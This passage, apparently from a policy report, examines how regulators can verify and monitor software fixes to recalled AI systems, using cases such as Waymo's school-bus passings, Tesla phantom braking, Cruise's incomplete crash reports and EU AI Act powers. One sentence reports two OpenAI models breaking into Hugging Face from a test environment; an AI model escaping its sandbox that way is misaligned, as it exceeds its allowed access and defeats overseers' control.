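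The paper also reports a statistical test that found no difference between the versions (*p* = 1.00). The test appears to have compared how often each version flagged a patient, which was 63 times for both, and not how often each was right. Among patients that only one version got right, version 2 was right about eight and version 1 about two, a split that would arise by luck about 5.5% of the time if neither version were better. So version 2 is probably a slight improvement, and the evidence of harm is limited to the two patients that only version 1 got right.

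The plan would have allowed much worse results, since version 2 could be up to ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Version 1 had a sensitivity of 41%, so a ten-point drop would mean finding about a quarter fewer patients. Any version also had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, which limited the possible decline. The maker had used the same 300 patients to validate version 1, so the comparison is not an independent trial, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. Reusing the same patients once probably does little harm, but a tenth reuse might be harmful.

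### Bio-creep

Allowing a small drop in performance makes sense for a single update, because no test of reasonable size can rule out a slight decline. But the drops can add up over repeated updates. If each version may be one percentage point less accurate than the one before, a device can fall from 95% to 85% accuracy over ten updates, even though every version passed its test. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

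Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how a device can get worse through a series of approved updates. Each version their hypothetical maker proposed lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Under a rule that compared each proposal only with the last approved version and tolerated a five-point drop, the device went through about nine updates, and both measures fell from about 79% to about 72%. This could happen without any dishonesty if the maker simplified the model, switched to cheaper measurements, or fitted its training data too closely.

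The first safeguard is to compare each proposal with every version approved so far. In the same simulation, this held the loss to about one point. The choice of comparison makes a large difference, as a device that starts at 90% shows. Honest improvements bring it to 96%, and then each proposal is one point worse than the last:

| A new version must be within one point of | Lowest accuracy it can reach |
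|---|---|
| The last version | No limit (86% after ten changes) |
| The last version and the original | 89% |
| Every earlier version | 95% |

FDA's 2024 edition describes the approach in the middle row. This approach prevents a device from performing much worse than the version FDA first authorised, but it allows the maker to lose every improvement made since. That is a serious gap after a recall, because the original may be the defective version. A later update could then gradually reintroduce the defect and still compare well with the original. For the failure that the remedy fixed, the regulator should make the repaired version's performance the new minimum.

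A bad update may also pass by luck if the maker tries often enough. To limit this, Feng and colleagues gave the maker an error budget, which capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. If the budget is spread evenly, each test can pass a bad update only a little over 1% of the time, compared with 5% under the looser rules. The maker would need about 50% more test cases to keep the same chance of recognising a good update. A more lenient form of the scheme restores some of the budget whenever the maker proves that a new version is better than the previous benchmark.

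This caution makes patients wait longer for improvements. When Feng and colleagues simulated a maker whose every proposal was four points better than the approved version, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run under the strict budget, 75.7% under the generous one, and 77.1% under the rule that checked only the last version. (They also mention a four-point gap between the final models, but their table of results shows almost none.) For a diagnostic aid, losing a point or two of average sensitivity to delay seems acceptable if it avoids a seven-point slide. Delay would be harder to justify for an urgent correction to a car that is already endangering people.

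The safeguards' guarantees also fail when the data shift over time. In another simulation, which version was better changed over time, and a device updated under the strict budget averaged 68.7%, against 71.1% for one that never changed. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), therefore developed approval rules for shifting data. Feng and colleagues doubted that any automatic rule could limit errors indefinitely without blocking too many good updates. They suggested that human experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

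## Monitoring the repaired system in use

Tests before release cover only the situations somebody thought to include, so a regulator also needs to know how the repaired system behaves in everyday use. The regulator learns of a failure in use only if somebody notices it, recognises that the system caused it, and reports it. Failures that injure nobody are the most likely to go unreported.

### From a failure to a regulator's record

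When NHTSA opened its school bus inquiry, it had only a media report, with no complaints from the public and no reports from Waymo. A bus driver was present each time a Waymo passed a stopped bus in Austin, but none of those drivers told the school district's police about the cars, according to Assistant Chief Travis Pickford in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The police discovered how serious the violations were only when the Atlanta case prompted them to review their camera footage.

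Failures in a clinic can be hard to notice. Suppose a program that reads scans misses a small tumour and the radiologist agrees with it. Months later the patient develops symptoms and goes to another hospital. For the error to be reported, a doctor there has to find the old scan, see the tumour on it, learn that software had read it, and tell someone. If the program had instead flagged a tumour that wasn't there, the radiologist might have noticed within minutes. If a regulator relies on complaints, a model that misses tumours can therefore look better than one that raises too many false alarms.

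US rules on medical devices (21 CFR Part 803) require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Makers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again. But a hospital doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so the maker may never hear of it.

The number of reports a regulator receives is roughly

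reports = failures × share noticed × share blamed on the system × share reported

If a system fails 1,000 times and people notice 30% of the failures, blame the system for half of those, and report a tenth of the ones they blame on it, the regulator receives 15 reports. A later fall to 5 reports could mean that failures have dropped by two thirds, or that people are noticing, blaming on the system, or reporting a smaller share of them. Even a real fall in failures may only mean that people are using the system less.

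### Tesla's unexpected braking

NHTSA closed a large inquiry in 2026 mainly on evidence of this kind. The inquiry, PE22002, covered Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The cars sometimes braked suddenly for no visible reason while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on, which drivers called phantom braking. When the inquiry opened on 16 February 2022, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counted 354 complaints in nine months. The closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), gives the number as 314 by the same date and doesn't explain the difference.

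Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to its mid-2021 switch from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. In February and March 2022, Tesla sent out software updates aimed at the problem.

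NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, by which time it covered 695,000 cars. Reported incidents had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency had identified no collisions and judged the hazard low. It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

The evidence that the hazard is low is fairly good. NHTSA and Tesla together held 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, and none involved a crash. People who have crashed are probably more likely to complain than people who were only frightened. The physics also supports NHTSA's view. At 70 mph, a driver two seconds behind is about 63 metres back. If the Tesla slows by 20 mph over three seconds and the driver behind does nothing, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres, which leaves several seconds to brake. A driver only half a second behind would have almost no room left.

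It is less clear that the 2022 updates fixed the fault. If the yearly figures are complaints to NHTSA, the agency received about 800 of its 1,182 complaints between the opening of the inquiry and the end of 2023. A breakdown of those 22 months would show whether complaints fell when the updates arrived, but the closing document doesn't give one.

Publicity affected the number of complaints. Complaints rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 less than seven weeks later, and NHTSA noted that the increase coincided with a related recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage. Complaints can therefore also fall when publicity fades.

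Complaints may also fall because drivers have grown used to the fault, stopped using cruise control, or complained once and seen no point in doing so again. Suppose each owner who is willing to complain does so only once, and a tenth of those who haven't yet complained do so each month. After two years only 0.9²⁴ ≈ 8% of them have yet to complain, so monthly complaints have fallen by 92% even if the cars brake in error as often as before.

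Each explanation predicts something different in the cars' own records:

| Why complaints might fall | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The updates of early 2022 worked | False braking per mile drops in each car once it has the update, but not in cars still waiting for it |
| Drivers got used to the fault | False braking per mile stays the same, and people who buy the cars second-hand still complain |
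| Publicity faded | False braking per mile stays the same, and complaints rise again after the next news story |
| Drivers stopped using the system | Miles driven with the system on fall |
| Later software worked | False braking per mile drops after a later release |

NHTSA had asked for much of this. *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) required Tesla to supply the software version and mileage for each incident, comparison data on cars from model years 2023 and 2024, and the speeds and braking forces in 148 clips that Tesla had identified as false slowdowns. The closing document gives no rate per mile and no results by software version, so an outsider can't check how far NHTSA could separate the explanations.

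A real improvement seems likely. Three complaints in six months is very few for 695,000 cars, some of which must by then have had new owners who weren't used to the fault. But those cars had also received four years of later software, which could have contributed as much to the improvement as the updates of early 2022.

A regulator should also check whether the fix has made the system worse in other ways. The simplest way to stop a car from braking for shadows is to require stronger evidence of an obstacle before it brakes, but the car may then brake too late for a real one. A drop in complaints about false braking would not reveal this, so the regulator needs to track frontal crashes over the same period.

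The case also shows how little evidence reaches a regulator directly. Tesla held 25,731 reports, about 22 times as many as NHTSA had received. NHTSA also lists 3,547 distinct vehicles but does not specify which reports they belong to. If they account for all 25,900 reports, the average affected car produced about seven, and only 0.5% of the cars were involved. A fault can therefore appear much more or less widespread depending on whether a regulator counts reports or cars.

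### The crash-reporting order

For automated driving, NHTSA uses mandatory crash reports as well as complaints. Since 2021, a standing order has required named companies (106 by May 2026) to report certain crashes. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since 16 June 2025. It applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it.

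A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For systems that do all the driving, such as Waymo's, the five-day limit also applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Makers of these systems must report less serious crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if their car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. The duty to report starts when the company hears of an alleged crash from any source, including a news story.

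The order's reporting requirements apply only to crashes, and its definition of a crash requires a "physical impact". If a driverless car illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone or anything, the pass doesn't have to be reported, even if the car nearly hits a child. It would become reportable if, for example, another driver swerved to avoid the car and hit a pedestrian.

The order didn't cover the Waymo pass in Austin on 12 January 2026 because there was no crash. The NTSB reconstructed that incident from video. But when a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA that day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026).

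Several organisations asked NHTSA to widen the order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because they would add to companies' work. It also declined to collect fleet mileage because it uses the order as an early warning, not for like-for-like comparisons, and said it could ask for mileage in an investigation. It rejected independent verification of the reports, partly because checking would delay them. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could reconsider these requests then.

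The agency's objection is reasonable for near misses in general, because they have no clear definition and a large fleet might generate thousands. It is much weaker for a specific violation that has already led to a recall. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours to prepare. At that rate, reporting all 24 of the passings that Austin's schools had recorded by mid-January 2026 would have taken Waymo 48 hours of work.

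Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version from the public reports, along with the description of the crash and whether the car was within its operating domain. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether a car that crashed had the remedy.

### What the cameras on Austin's buses add

Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Software picks out possible violations and sends the footage to BusPatrol, the company that runs the system. According to Fox 7 Austin, BusPatrol's staff filter the clips, the school police decide which are violations, and the registered owner gets a citation by post. Waymo's only part in this process is to receive the citation.

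An opinion column in School Transportation News notes that fines pay for the programme. BusPatrol therefore has an incentive to find violations, whereas a maker has an incentive to overlook them. The police review and the video itself limit the risk that BusPatrol exaggerates.

The number of recorded violations also depends on how many buses have cameras. School Transportation News reported that the district put cameras on all 519 buses in 2024, but according to FOX 7 Austin's *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year*, only about 300 of 551 buses had them before that school year. If FOX 7 Austin is right, the number of buses with cameras rose by about 84% just as Waymo released the update it blamed for the passings. Recorded violations could therefore have risen in August 2025 even if the cars were driving no differently. A lack of earlier videos from Austin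 is thus weak evidence that the problem began with that release.

The same doubt applies to Atlanta's records. Education Week reported that schools there had recorded nine passings by Waymo cars "since May 2025". The update can't have caused any that happened before 20 August.

Cameras on school buses record when a Waymo car fails to stop, but not when it stops correctly or which software version it is running. NHTSA had to ask Waymo for that information.

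A regulator with two lists of failures can also estimate how many failures are missing from both. Suppose Waymo's own monitoring found 20 passings in a city, bus cameras found 24, and 16 appear on both lists. Waymo found 16 of the cameras' 24, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all passings, the total is 20 ÷ ⅔ = 30. The two lists together contain 28 different passings, so about two are missing from both.

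This works only if the lists are independent. Waymo's list will include passings it learned of from citations, so the regulator should count only those on the list that Waymo found before the citation arrived. To identify these, the regulator needs to know how Waymo first learned of each incident, which NHTSA asked in its December letter. If some passings are hard for both Waymo and the cameras to detect, the estimate will be too low.

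### A monitoring plan

A regulator and a maker should agree on a monitoring plan before the remedy is released, because otherwise either side can choose the dates that suit it. When NHTSA opened its recall query in November 2026, Waymo pointed out that it had received no citations since March. A count that starts just after the last failure will at first show no failures. If the parties had agreed in advance to count from 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update, the total would have included the passings in December and January.

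For the invented fleet that meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week, a plan might run as follows:

- Monitoring starts when the last car has the remedy. It continues for a full school year and at least 30,000 meetings with stopped buses, whichever takes longer. The full year ensures that the data include low winter sun.
- The maker logs every meeting, including those where the car behaved correctly, with the date, place, conditions and exact software version. It reports results for each version and for all versions together.
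- School districts send their footage of violations directly to the regulator, which compares it with the maker's log.
- The regulator reopens the case if a block of 10,000 meetings contains 11 or more passings.
- It also reopens the case if a car passes a bus in one of the clear-cut situations on the published list, or if the cameras show passings that the maker's log has repeatedly missed.

The figure of 11 comes from balancing false alarms against missed failures. Assuming that passings occur independently, the chance that a block reaches the trigger is:

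| True failure rate | Chance of 11 or more passings in 10,000 meetings |
|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000, as measured after the update | 1.4% |
| 15 in 10,000, the pass mark | 88% |
| 20 in 10,000, the rate before the update | 99% |

A 36-week school year contains about seven such blocks, so a fleet whose performance hasn't changed would still have about a 9% chance of setting off the trigger at least once. That seems acceptable if reopening the case leads to another look at the data rather than an automatic ban. A lower trigger would catch a relapse sooner but cause more false alarms. If passings cluster at a few awkward stops, false alarms will be more common than the table shows.

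When the maker releases a new version, the regulator should start a fresh block but keep the old totals. Otherwise a maker could avoid the trigger by releasing an update whenever the count got close to 11.

Cameras in Austin recorded illegal passings on 11, 13 and 19 December 2025, so even a simple rule to review the remedy after three further passings would have started a review more than ten months before the recall query began. NHTSA's original inquiry was still open during those months, but no published threshold required the agency to reconsider the remedy.

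### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) requires makers of medical devices to plan their monitoring in advance and collect data on each device throughout its life. The plan must include indicators and thresholds for reassessing the device's risks. The maker must report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a serious threat to public health. An incident is serious if it led, or "might have led", to death or a serious decline in someone's health. The maker may therefore have to report that its software missed a brain haemorrhage even if a radiologist caught it in time to prevent harm.

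The regulation also requires the maker to report a statistically significant increase in less serious problems if it could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The plan must state the statistical method and the observation period, which makes it harder to choose convenient dates afterwards. For all but the lowest-risk class of devices, makers must also write regular safety reports that include sales, the estimated number of users and, where practicable, how often people use the device. These figures give an authority at least a rough measure of exposure.

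The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) sets similar duties for high-risk AI, such as software that ranks emergency calls or job applicants, but they don't apply until December 2027. The Act mostly leaves vehicles to separate approval rules. Its definition of a serious incident is narrower in one way, because the harm must have happened. If software gives a heart attack low priority and a dispatcher corrects it in time, the maker doesn't have to report a serious incident. But the definition is also broader because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so hiring software that illegally discriminates can cause a reportable incident without injuring anyone.

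| | US crash-reporting order | EU medical devices | EU high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the maker report a dangerous failure that harmed nobody? | Only if there was a crash | Yes, if it might have led to death or serious harm to health | Generally no, unless it breached fundamental-rights law |
| Usual deadline for the most serious events | 5 days | 15 days, or 10 after a death | 15 days, or 10 after a death |
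| Must the maker supply exposure data? | No, but NHTSA can ask for it | Yes, in regular reports for most classes | The Act sets no specific measure |

After a serious incident, the AI Act also requires the maker to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This rule suits learned models particularly well because it helps preserve the defective version for a side-by-side test.

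Neither EU law requires a data source outside the maker's control, and both have the maker write its own monitoring plan. A device maker could choose thresholds so lenient that its device never reaches them, unless an authority or an approved inspection body objects. The AI Act's rule on keeping logs is also weak for seasonal faults. Makers and users must keep logs for a suitable period of at least six months, so an authority that opens a case in August may find no logs from the previous winter.

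## Legal powers to obtain evidence and reject a remedy

Most checks on a remedy need evidence that only the maker holds, so a regulator needs a legal right to that evidence. It also needs the power to act when the evidence shows that the remedy doesn't work.

### What a regulator must be able to demand

| Evidence or right | What the regulator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Logs of failures and of ordinary operation, with software versions | Calculate a failure rate, or compare units with and without the remedy |
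| Both versions of the software, in working order | Run them on the same cases to see what the remedy corrected and what it broke |
| Training records | Tell whether a test case played a part in the repair |
| Test records, including failed attempts | Tell a pass on the first attempt from a pass on the tenth |
| The maker's analysis of the cause, with the data behind it | Judge whether the same fault could do harm elsewhere |
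| Permission to run its own tests | Check the maker's results on cases the maker hasn't seen |

Being able to test both the original and the fixed version is probably the most valuable of these powers, because testing works even if the maker's explanation is wrong. California's air regulator exposed Volkswagen's diesel software by testing, without reading the code. A few hundred tests may never trigger a rare failure, so the regulator also needs the logs.

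A regulator can use its right to evidence only if the evidence still exists. An over-the-air update overwrites the old version in every car, and the maker may have no reason to keep a working copy. China's technical guidelines for these updates, gov.cn's *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, require makers of cars with driver assistance to keep the initial and updated software versions and protect the version in the car from tampering. An inspector must also be able to read the version number through a standard electronic connection. The US list of what a defect report must contain has no such item.

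Once NHTSA opens an investigation, it can demand almost any written information. In its 2024 letter to Tesla about the Autopilot recall, NHTSA asked for drafts and internal messages as well as finished documents. For each part of the remedy, it requested a list of every test, simulation and study that Tesla had done or planned, with dates and findings. If Tesla withheld a document as legally privileged, it had to identify the document, its author and everyone who had received it. Tesla could be fined for each day it failed to answer, up to a total of $135.8 million for a related series of violations.

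None of the letter's 17 requests was for a copy of the software or for training data. That was reasonable for a defect in how a car supervises its driver, which NHTSA's test centre could examine by driving the cars. The agency would need both the software and the training data to examine a fault in a learned model's perception.

### What Cruise's reports left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement signed in September 2024, the Cruise car braked but hit the pedestrian, who fell underneath it. The car stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

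NHTSA's crash-reporting order required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise filed reports on 3 and 11 October that left out everything after the car first stopped, and described the dragging only in an updated report on 3 November. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed the earlier reports, and the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also added missing details to four reports on other, less serious crashes.

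On 3 October, before filing its first report, Cruise did give NHTSA a video that included the period after the crash. NHTSA said in its settlement announcement that it had requested the video and discovered the omission by watching it.

The omission changes what the remedy has to correct. According to the written account, the car failed to avoid someone another vehicle had thrown in front of it, which might have happened to a careful human driver too. The dragging was a separate failure in how the car behaved after the collision. A regulator who knew only the written account would have had no reason to ask whether Cruise had fixed that second failure. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update a month after the crash (Chapman 2024, *NHTSA*, Associated Press).

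NHTSA could catch this omission because the dragging was visible on video. A selective account of why a model failed is harder to catch, because a regulator can check it only against the car's internal records.

The settlement gave NHTSA much of what it lacks in an ordinary recall. Every 90 days for two years, Cruise had to report:

- the number of cars and miles driven in each postal area
- a summary of each material software update expected to affect the driving
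- known traffic violations, including those that nobody had ticketed
- the measures and thresholds it used to decide whether to expand or reduce its service.

Similar terms for Waymo would have covered cases where its vehicles illegally passed school buses, even without a crash or a citation. But Cruise had to supply only summaries, after releasing the updates, and didn't have to hand over the software or its tests. There was also little time to see whether the arrangement worked, because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

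### Review before release or after it

Most regimes let the maker release a correction before anyone outside the company has examined it. They differ more in what regulators can do afterwards.

| Regime | Does an authority examine the remedy before release? | What can happen if the remedy is inadequate? |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle law | No | NHTSA can hold a hearing and order further action |
| Chinese rules on driver assistance | Usually not, though some changes need a permit | The authorities can require another recall |
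| UN Regulation No. 156 | Only if the update affects something the authority has approved | The authority can refuse or withdraw approval |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Generally no | National authorities must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | The Commission can require changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall, and impose fines |

#### The US hearing

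Under § 30120(e) of the U.S. Code, NHTSA can hold a hearing on whether a manufacturer has "reasonably met the remedy requirements". Any interested person can apply for a hearing and give evidence, so a school district could ask for one on Waymo. If NHTSA decides that the manufacturer has not met the requirements, it must order specific further action.

Hearings of this kind are rare. The best-known took place in July 2015 and concerned Fiat Chrysler's handling of 23 recalls. Later that month the company accepted penalties of up to $105 million and agreed to buy back some vehicles. The possibility of a hearing probably influences manufacturers more than the hearings themselves do.

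In a case about a learned model, much of the argument would be over the standard, because the statute doesn't define "reasonably" and a maker could point out that nobody had told it what failure rate was acceptable. Agreeing on a pass mark at the start of the recall would remove that defence.

#### China's rules and the Xiaomi recall

On 25 February 2025 China's industry ministry and its market regulator issued joint rules for cars that have driver assistance and receive updates over the air. A summary by a law firm, CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, sets out four classes of update:

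- If an update leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged, the maker files a record and can then release it.
- If it changes those parameters, the maker must first get a permit for the changed product.
- If it concerns autonomous driving, the maker needs a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market.
- If it corrects a defect, the maker follows the recall rules and immediately stops making and selling the defective cars. If the correction changes the main parameters, production can resume only after the maker gets a permit.

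The official explanation of the rules, reprinted in China Electronics News' *推动智能网联汽车产业持续健康发展* (2025), presents the recall route as a flexible way to make urgent corrections. Cars already on the road can get the update quickly, while the ban on sales gives the maker a reason to complete the correction.

This classification fits learned models imperfectly. Retraining can change how a car behaves without changing any parameter on the official list, and the classification relies on the maker's own assessment of the update's effects. Where no national standard prescribes a test, the maker can also submit its own test report, based on its own specifications. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) describes a standard that sets requirements for the systems' functions and for recording data, and that should narrow this gap from 1 January 2027.

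The rules are stronger on evidence from use. According to CMS, makers must report a crash within 48 hours, or within 24 hours if it injures or kills someone. Every quarter, they must also report events without a crash, such as the system switching itself off after a fault, and the total distance and time driven with the system on. The US crash-reporting order leaves out this exposure data.

In September 2025 the carmaker Xiaomi recalled its SU7 electric car. In March of that year, according to Insurance Journal's *China's EV Automaker Xiaomi to Fix Assisted Driving Issue* (2025), an SU7 had hit a cement pole beside a highway at 97 km/h and caught fire, seconds after its driver took over from the assistance system. Three people died. Xiaomi said that the system had warned of obstacles ahead.

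The recall covered 116,887 cars, nearly a third of the SU7s delivered, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. Xiaomi began sending out the software update on the day the regulator announced the recall. According to the regulator's notice, reposted by TAIBO as *Partial vehicles with L2 assisted driving pose safety hazards* (2025), the cars may not adequately recognize, warn of or handle "extreme special scenarios" during assisted driving on highways. The notice describes the remedy as a free software upgrade that will eliminate the hazard.

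The notice doesn't name any of the scenarios, mention the March crash, or give a test or a pass mark. Xiaomi may have told the regulator more in private, but nobody else could use the notice to check the remedy. If an updated SU7 failed to recognise a closed lane next year, nobody could tell from the notice whether this was the original defect or a new one.

Under China's recall regulation, the authorities arrange for experts with no stake in the manufacturer to assess whether a remedy has removed the defect. If it hasn't, the authorities can require another recall. If experts have assessed Xiaomi's update, their findings don't appear to be public.

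Such assessments matter more as software recalls grow. Only 13 of China's 190 vehicle recalls in 2025 used over-the-air updates, but they covered a quarter of the recalled vehicles, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The regulator appears to intervene, since the same source reports that it urged makers to carry out 55 of the 190 recalls.

#### Approval under the UN regulations

The EU, Japan and many other places apply UN vehicle regulations, which require approval before sale. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, extends that approach to software updates. An authority first audits how the maker manages updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The maker then assesses whether each update affects anything the authority has approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the maker needs the authority's agreement before releasing the update. Otherwise, the maker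 records the assessment, which the authority can inspect later, and can release the update without asking.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, adds tests of how the car drives. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety analysis, and the car must record when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over.

A regulator under these rules can reject a bad remedy before it reaches the road, which NHTSA can't do. The weak point is again that the maker decides which updates need approval. A maker could conclude in good faith that a retrained model affects nothing on the approval certificate, then discover otherwise when a car fails. It would be safer to presume that any change to the weights of a safety-critical model needs review, unless a comparison of the old and new versions shows otherwise.

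#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives national authorities strong powers over high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 20, a maker that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the maker must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities what corrective action it has taken.

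Article 79 covers cases where an authority itself finds the problem. The authority can require the maker to correct the system, normally within 15 working days. If the maker doesn't take adequate action in time, the authority must restrict or ban the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

Fifteen working days is long enough to switch a system off or restore an earlier version, but usually too short to retrain a model and gather evidence about rare failures. An authority would therefore have to judge most remedies on tests alone and keep monitoring the system afterwards. The Act doesn't define what makes a correction adequate.

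Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have been exhausted or proved insufficient. This order makes sense for a learned model, because authorities can usually learn more from the data than from the code. The article doesn't explicitly mention weights or earlier versions, although the EU's general product-safety powers may cover them.

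None of this helps with a high-risk system yet, because an amendment of July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect under the AI Act on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), and it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, obtaining access to the model and its source code (Article 92). It can also require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

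Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. But an authority must know about a failure before it can ask about the remedy. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

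Withdrawal also works only while the provider controls the model. The Commission could make a provider take a faulty chatbot off its servers, but it couldn't retrieve weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Makers' objections, and some answers

#### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Training data, test methods and failure logs can be valuable to a competitor. NHTSA therefore accepts two versions of a manufacturer's answers: a complete one for the agency and a public one with the secrets removed. The manufacturer must justify what it wants removed.

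Keeping evidence confidential protects the maker but can leave the public unable to check the regulator's conclusion. For example, NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents in its Waymo school bus query. It would be better to keep designs, data and code confidential but publish the software version and the number of failures and exposures, which give a competitor little help in copying a product.

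Theft of the weights is a more serious concern. Anyone who steals the weights of a powerful model can run it without the maker's safeguards, and a regulator that stored copies from several companies would be an attractive target for thieves. Remote access avoids this risk because the weights stay with the maker, while the regulator sends in its test cases and receives the outputs.

If the regulator tests a model remotely, the maker can record the secret test cases, and the regulator can't easily confirm that the model it is testing is the one the public uses. Both sides are better protected if an inspector runs the test on a computer with no network connection, checks the hash of the weights there, and wipes the computer's storage afterwards. Outside assessors could also work inside the company, as some now do at AI laboratories. The problem is smaller for cars, because every vehicle on the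 street already contains a working copy of the driving software.

#### Reluctance to report

A company that improves its software every few weeks shouldn't have to admit a defect and file a recall each time, because that would give it a reason to delay safety improvements or describe them vaguely. But if makers can decide freely which updates are ordinary, they can correct a defect without telling anyone. For each relevant update outside the Autopilot recall, NHTSA asked Tesla whether it would file a recall and, if not, for its technical or legal reasons.

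A regulator can require makers to report software updates without treating a report as a finding of a defect. China requires a record of every update, and Cruise's settlement required a summary of every material one, but neither filing counts as an admission. A maker that releases software every six weeks would file about nine records a year, and the regulator could look closely at those that seem to correct a hazard.

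Penalties for concealment also have to be large enough. Suppose that reporting a defect would cost a maker $5 million in legal claims and lost business, and that a concealed defect has a 10% chance of coming to light. Concealment is then cheaper unless the penalty exceeds $50 million:

$5 million ÷ 0.10 = $50 million

The US maximum fine of $135.8 million would be enough in this example, but Cruise's $1.5 million fine would not. The fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) that a Chinese maker faces for persistently refusing to cooperate with a defect investigation would also be too small. Regulators have other deterrents besides fines. China can revoke a maker's licence in severe cases, and Cruise probably lost far more when California stopped its driverless service than it paid to NHTSA.

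In August 2025 the same two Chinese authorities proposed an explicit ban on using updates to hide defects (SAMR and MIIT, 2025). Their draft would also forbid makers from sending customers insufficiently tested software.

#### Delay to urgent corrections

Review before release can cost lives if the old version stays in use meanwhile. Suppose a defect injures two people a week and a review takes six weeks. The proposed update has an 80% chance of removing the fault, a 15% chance of making no difference and a 5% chance of raising the injuries to ten a week. Waiting for the review leads to 12 injuries. The expected number if the maker releases the update at once is

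6 × (0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 10) = 4.8

Immediate release is better here unless a bad update would injure more than 34 people a week. If the maker can recognise a bad update and restore the old version within a week, that threshold rises to 194. Being able to restore the old version quickly may therefore improve safety more than a review before release. These thresholds no longer apply if the product can be taken out of use during the review, because waiting then injures nobody.

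US practice already allows companies to take emergency action before filing a recall report. Waymo's cars could drive into floodwater, so the company restricted their operation in bad weather and updated their maps. All 3,791 vehicles had these interim measures by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Waymo filed its recall report on 1 May, when it still had no final remedy. In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA set no date for a final remedy or for evidence that it worked.

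An emergency rule could keep this speed and add the missing deadlines:

1. The maker tells the regulator on the day of release what it is changing and why, and supplies the hash of the new version.
2. It keeps the old version in working order, along with the logs from before the change.
3. Within 30 days, it hands over its test records and its analysis of the cause, and the regulator starts its own tests.
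4. By a later date, set according to how often the hazard arises, it supplies enough data from use to compare with the pass mark.
5. If the maker misses a deadline or the remedy misses the pass mark, its permission to keep using the update lapses.

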